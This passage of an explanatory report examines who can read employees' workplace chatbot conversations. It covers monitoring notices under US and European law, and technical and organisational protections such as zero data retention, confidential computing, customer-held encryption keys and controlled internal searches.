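Many employees also hide their AI use, mostly for reasons other than monitoring. Axios' *Secret chatbot use causes workplace rifts* (2025) reports that 42% of office workers used generative AI at work and that one in three of them kept it secret. In the survey TechRadar covered, a third of AI users said they would avoid telling their managers. About 30% cited restrictive policies or colleagues' reactions, and 29% cited unclear rules.

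Embarrassment may also keep people from discussing their AI use, according to interviews in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026). One woman avoided talking about it with older colleagues because they would ask why she didn't "look at books and do it manually". A notice about chat logs would not help her, though clearer rules might help people who don't know whether they are allowed to use AI.

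Clear rules may reassure people. Among the 121 participants in Nirschl and colleagues' survey who knew of no AI policy at work, those more worried about privacy used ChatGPT less often (standardised effect −0.23, where zero means no relationship) and for fewer tasks (−0.26). The researchers found no such effect among the 103 people with a policy. But a modest effect might not show up in a group that small, and employers with policies may differ in other ways.

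Knowing about a risk does not always make people more careful. In Martin's survey, only 20% of users who suspected that AI companies save or review chats had repeatedly held back sensitive details, compared with 50% of those who assumed their chats were private. Perhaps those who assumed privacy felt safe because they had already left out sensitive details.

A reminder at the moment of typing may work better. Seven participants in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), which put a privacy panel inside a chatbot, said the study had made them more cautious or thoughtful about what they typed. One said it had "opened my eyes to how much data I was feeding the chatbots". The study was small and relied on participants' own accounts, and their caution may not have lasted.

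A notice should persuade people to remove customers' names from prompts without discouraging them from asking about panic attacks. *What Does Success Look Like?* (2025), a study of an AI assistant that helps people think about the purpose of their meetings, warns that monitoring could expose users' doubts, conflicts and mistakes. If users knew their manager might read their answers, they would probably write something bland and get little from the assistant.

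### The same notice in Ohio and Munich

Suppose a company tells its employees in Ohio, "We may review anything you type on a work device." The notice warns employees that they may be monitored, but it could also increase what the company may lawfully read, because it weakens an employee's claim that she expected privacy and helps the company argue that she consented.

In Munich, the company has to tell staff about monitoring, but telling them does not by itself make the monitoring lawful, because courts also consider the other Bărbulescu factors. The UK has similar requirements.

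American employers have a reason to write notices as broadly as possible, since a company that reserves the right to read everything is less likely to go beyond what it announced. But staff learn very little from a broad notice about what the company actually does. European employers have more reason to be specific, because they must be able to justify a particular purpose.

### What workplace users are told

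When people set up a Claude workplace account, Anthropic tells them that the Primary Owner can export their data. They probably see this notice long before they have anything private to discuss. It is reasonably clear about who can get the data, but it does not give the employer's reasons for looking or promise to tell anyone afterwards, and it refers users to the Primary Owner for the organisation's own policies. Incognito chats are marked with a black border and the words "Incognito chat". An Anthropic help page explains that employers can still export these chats, but an employee who sees only the label could easily think their employer can't read them.

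Google notifies users that administrators or Vault users may still see deleted and temporary Gemini chats, and this notice comes closer to the moment when people need it. But an employee can't tell from the word "may" whether anyone at her company looks at chats, or why. Google could hardly be more specific, because it writes for thousands of employers with different rules, so only the employer can supply those details.

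Employers don't always tell employees who might read their messages or why. A policy like Pure Power Boot Camp's, which denied staff any right to privacy on its system, may help an employer in court but doesn't include this information.

### What a useful notice would state

A useful notice could be short. A company that stores its employees' chats might write something like this:

| Subject | Example |
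|---|---|
| Tools | "This covers Claude on your work account and any chatbot you use on a work laptop, even with a personal account. It does not cover your own phone." |
| Content or metadata | "We store everything you type and the replies, including incognito chats and chats you delete. We also record when you use each tool." |
| Who may look | "Two people in the legal team can open the text. We list their names below. Your manager cannot open it." |
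| Reasons | "They may look only to investigate a specific suspected leak or a formal complaint, or to meet a legal duty. We never use chats for appraisals." |
| How long | "We delete the text after 90 days unless we need it for a lawsuit or an open investigation." |
| Afterwards | "If someone reads your chats, we will tell you within 30 days, or once telling you would no longer harm the investigation." |

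Employers would probably resist the last promise most, since they wouldn't want to warn an employee they suspect of theft. The notice therefore allows a delay. Without that promise, employees would have little chance of discovering that someone had broken the others.

The UK government suggests that employers use short summaries, FAQs or team briefings instead of relying only on a privacy notice. It also wants workers to know how monitoring may influence decisions about them. The two most important facts are that the employer stores chats and who can open them. An employer could put these beside the box where people type, with a link to the rest. It would also have to update the notice before switching on a new feature, or employees would be relying on outdated promises.

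### When the manager has access

This notice would help the employee with the panic attacks if she worked for a large company. She would learn that her manager can't open her chats, but that the legal team could read them after a formal complaint. She might then write her first drafts somewhere else.

At a company of ten people, an employee's manager might be the Primary Owner. An honest notice would then name the manager as the person who can read her chats. The notice is useful only if she sees it before she starts typing.

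The other promises would do little to protect her, because her manager would decide whether he had a good enough reason to look and would be responsible for telling her afterwards. If she followed Anthropic's advice to take privacy questions to the account owner, she would have to ask her manager whether he can read her complaint about him.

The notice therefore needs another line for this situation, such as "If your concern is about someone who can open chats, contact this person instead." At a small company, this could be another director or an outside adviser. That person would need the power to stop the manager from exporting her chats, because otherwise she could only complain after he had read them.

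## Technical and organisational limits on access

A manager's promise never to read staff chats, even if kept, does not stop a court or a thief from obtaining them. OpenAI had told users it would erase deleted chats within 30 days, but a court ordered it to keep them.

Employees have stronger protection if the people who might want to read a chat cannot, because they lack either a copy of it or the key to decrypt it. This protection is rarely permanent, since a company can usually change its software to regain access. Outsiders therefore need a way to detect such a change.

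### Why ordinary end-to-end encryption does not fit

If the employee uses Signal to text a friend about her panic attacks, her phone encrypts the message and only her friend's phone can decrypt it, so Signal passes on text it can't read. With a chatbot, the provider's server is the other end of the conversation, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) explains.

A provider can encrypt a prompt in transit and in storage. But the model has to work on readable text, so the prompt is unencrypted in the server's memory during processing, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Incognito and locked chats do not change this.

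Cryptographers have ways to compute on data without decrypting it, or to split the work among several companies so that none of them sees all the data. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of a Google system by the security company NCC Group, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) write that these methods can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature. Running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, the model must process unencrypted text and users must trust whoever made the chips.

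### Running the model on the user's device

The simplest way to keep a prompt from the provider is to run the model on the user's own phone or laptop. Apple does this for simple Siri requests and sends harder ones to servers, according to The Next Web. Google also used to process its most sensitive data on the device, but *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (Google, 2025) explains that newer assistants need deeper reasoning than a device can always provide. A small on-device model could probably tidy up an employee's complaint but might handle a question about employment law badly.

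Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, recommend removing personal details from a prompt on the device before sending it to a stronger model elsewhere. This could remove the name of a user's manager, but not a mention of panic attacks if the user is asking about them.

Running a chatbot's model on the user's device does not protect conversations from someone who controls that device. An employer's software could still capture what an employee types on a managed laptop, and police who search a user's phone could find any chats saved on it.

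### Zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider does not store prompts after processing them. OpenAI offers this to approved customers of its API, which companies use to build its models into their own software. Otherwise, it keeps these customers' prompts and replies in safety logs for up to 30 days. The company behind a wellbeing app could get such an agreement, but someone with a personal ChatGPT account could not.

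Mireshghallah and Li note that customers with these agreements were exempt from the 2025 court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats.

According to OpenAI, some API features still store content under zero retention, including saved conversations and uploaded files, which remain until the customer deletes them. The company also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. It can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice. On Claude's Enterprise plan, Anthropic offers zero retention for Claude Code, its programming tool, but not for ordinary chats, which it stores.

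Providers disagree about whether zero retention is safe with their most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for models such as Claude Fable 5.2, with temporary exceptions for some business customers. The company argues that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each request and then discards it will miss such misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts much of this argument but proposes "Private Safety Processing", in which software examines related conversations and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a problem.

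To use that system with zero retention, a customer has to store the conversations on infrastructure it controls. This leaves the employer, perhaps for the first time, with a log that the provider does not have. An employee who hears that her company has "zero data retention" could easily assume, wrongly, that no one stores her conversations.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a provider run a model on its own servers without being able to see the text. It relies on a sealed area inside the processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts the memory there with keys that the server's operator never has, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025), in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe one version for chatbots. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

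1. The provider publishes its software, along with a fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software.
2. When the server starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software actually loaded and signs a certificate, called an attestation.
3. The user's app compares the two fingerprints and sends nothing unless they match.
4. The app and the sealed area agree on a temporary key, and the app uses it to encrypt the prompt.
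5. The software in the sealed area decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply before sending it back.

An attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is harmless. If the published code included a line that saved every prompt, the fingerprints would still match, so somebody has to read the code.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting data between the processors slows a small model by less than 7% and a large one by almost nothing.

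When a provider makes its staff technically unable to read chats, they can no longer check a flagged chat to judge whether "I could kill him" is a figure of speech. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that technical guarantees are stronger than policy alone, but lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

### Apple, Google and Confer

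Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for its devices. The servers must keep no user data after they reply, give administrators no special access while they run, and prevent an attacker from singling out one user. Apple's devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved, and Apple publishes that software for inspection.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra precautions there, including a hardware ledger that nobody can rewrite, but says Apple would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

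The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined how Apple sets up and protects the servers, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The examination covered the year to 30 April 2026, before the move into Google's data centres. Apple adds that the auditors did not set out to assess the integrity of its AI services.

Google's Private AI Compute serves a similar purpose for features on its Pixel phones. Ten NCC Group consultants spent a combined 100 working days reviewing it. They found a flaw in the timing of messages that might reveal who had sent a request, but rated it hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform underlying the sealed areas.

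Anderson and colleagues concluded that a rogue administrator at Google, acting alone, could not extract users' data. Google "as a whole organization" still could, for example by having the attestation program that verifies its servers approve an altered server that copies everything. At the time of the review, Google published digital fingerprints of its software but had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestations.

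Confer, from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, is closer to what the employee would need because it is a general chatbot. According to heise online's *Confer*, users sign in with a passkey, and the encryption keys derived from it never leave their device. The model runs in sealed hardware. People with the expertise can check the server's code, as Freedom of the Press Foundation notes, but most users will have to trust that someone else has checked it.

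The large chatbot companies are moving the same way. Meta already has Incognito Chat on WhatsApp, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private processing, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

### How sealed systems have failed

In November 2026 an attacker broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential computing. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the program that ran the models inside the sealed hardware, and could have seen users' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI acknowledges in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that sealed hardware doesn't protect against flaws in the software inside it.

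There were public warning signs before the attack. In August, a company that reviews NEAR AI's software had noticed that some of SGLang's controls had no password, but it missed the two flaws that the attacker combined to reach those controls and run code. Miller writes that the only professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI and Phala, a similar provider, was a 2025 audit of one shared component. Phala also had a breach, on a server it was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

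Someone with physical access to a server can also obtain its data. In an attack called TEE.Fail, researchers placed a device between the processor and its memory and exploited encryption that produced the same output for the same text. Users therefore have to trust the data centre's owner to guard the machines.

Confidential computing still limits the damage from these serious failures. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had reached stored Private Chat conversations, whereas someone who broke into an ordinary provider's systems might find years of them.

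### Customer-managed encryption keys

Some providers let an employer hold the key that encrypts its stored chats. The provider's staff can't read those chats without the key, which the employer can withdraw. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version in which the employer also keeps the safety logs in its own cloud account. Anthropic planned to release this version in autumn 2026.

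This protects the employer from the provider, but it doesn't protect an employee from her employer, which has the key. It could leave her worse off in one respect, because the employer's staff, not Anthropic's, review anything the safety software flags. That software looks for things like cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, so her message about panic attacks should not trigger it. If it did by mistake, a colleague might read the message.

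There is one side benefit for staff. Anthropic does not offer Smart Reports to organisations that manage their own keys.

### Controls on the employer's own searches

If the employer keeps chats, the remaining protection is to make them harder to open without a good reason. Most of these controls are ordinary office procedure:

- **Separate roles.** The person who wants the information should not be able to run the search. Microsoft also requires a separate role to delete Copilot messages, so an investigator without it can't destroy evidence that embarrasses the company.
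- **Approval by two people.** Google uses this for access to crash records from Private AI Compute. It works only if the second person is free to refuse.
- **A stated reason.** The request should name the suspicion, the people and the dates. In Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery*, the description of a new case is optional, so the employer has to make it compulsory.
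- **A log of searches.** OpenAI logs requests to its compliance interface, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives its own activity log a life of six years. A log deters snooping only if someone other than the searcher reads it.
- **Short retention.** Nobody can search a chat that the company erased last month, unless a copy survives in an archive.
- **A separate wellbeing service.** If the app company holds the records, the employer's administrators normally have nothing to search.

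Hiding names in reports helps less, because the text can identify its author.

The table shows whether each measure would keep the employee's message from each of five possible readers, assuming the measure works as intended. "Only at the provider" means the provider would have no readable copy to hand over or lose, although someone else might have one.

| Measure | Provider's staff | Employer's administrator | Court | Police | Thief |
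|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to look | While the provider keeps it | While the employer keeps it | No | No | No |
| Model on her own phone | Yes | Yes | Not if she saved the chat | Not if they search the phone | Not if they unlock the phone |
| Zero data retention | Mostly | Not if the employer keeps a copy | Only at the provider | Only at the provider | Only at the provider |
| Confidential computing, used on her own phone | Mostly | Yes | Only at the provider | Only at the provider | Mostly |
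| Customer-managed keys | Stored copies only | No | Only at the provider | Only at the provider | Only at the provider |
| Internal search controls | No | Partly | No | No | Slightly, as fewer accounts can open the archive |
| Short retention | Older chats | Older chats | Older chats, unless under legal hold | Older chats, unless under legal hold | Older chats |
| Wellbeing service with its own records | No | Usually | Only at the employer | Only at the employer | Only at the employer |

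A court could still order the employee to produce any chat she has saved. Encryption can't prevent that, though a legal rule such as the proposed AI privilege might.

### A search request

Suppose the employee works for an 800-person company that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot. Her manager suspects she told a competitor the price of a bid for a harbour contract and asks for six months of her chats.

The manager can't open the chats himself, so he sends the legal team a form with his reason. A lawyer refuses to approve a search of six months of chats and asks for the file records first. They show that three people, including the manager, opened the price list between 3 and 5 November. The lawyer approves a search for the words "harbour bid" in all three people's chats from those three days. The company's data protection officer, who does not report to the manager or the lawyer, must also agree,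 and does.

An investigator then creates a case in Microsoft Purview and enters the number of the approved request. She selects the three mailboxes, limits the search to Copilot activity, and adds the dates and keywords. She does not select the option to collect everything from the surrounding 12 hours.

The search finds five prompts, four of them about formatting a spreadsheet. In the fifth, the employee wrote that she had had a panic attack before the harbour bid meeting and asked how to complain about her manager. The investigator marks this prompt as irrelevant and reports only that the search found no evidence of a leak. The following month, an auditor checks the log to confirm that the search matched the approval, and the company tells all three people about the search.

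The manager never learns of the complaint, but one colleague has now read about the panic attacks. Narrowing the search made that exposure less likely but did not rule it out. The procedure also works only if the company follows it, since an investigator with the same role could have run the six-month search without asking anyone.

A company of ten would struggle to find enough independent people. It could ask an outside lawyer to approve searches, but a manager who is also the Claude account's Primary Owner could still request an export without telling the lawyer.

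### Firms that must keep records

Banks and brokers can't adopt some of these limits, because regulators require them to keep certain business records and supervise their staff. For example, a broker could not advise clients through a chatbot that leaves no record, and the firm could not delete that advice after 90 days.

A firm that must keep records can still limit how many people open them. Regulated firms told Anthropic that they already have strict rules on who may see material such as privileged legal documents and unpublished financial information, and staff trained to handle it. They could apply the same restrictions to chat logs, with separate roles, two approvals and a stated reason for access, and a record of access that someone checks.

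Companies can also keep the provider from reading their conversations. A bank could combine zero retention at the provider with its own archive, or hold the encryption keys to whatever the provider stores. Anthropic designed its system with a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers who want confidential computing can check a sealed server before sending it any data.

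If its lawyers agree, a bank could archive the chats of staff who advise clients separately, keeping them for as long as the rules require and deleting everyone else's much sooner. It could also pay for a wellbeing service that holds its own records, so that a broker who has panic attacks can ask about them without using the account her supervisors have to check.
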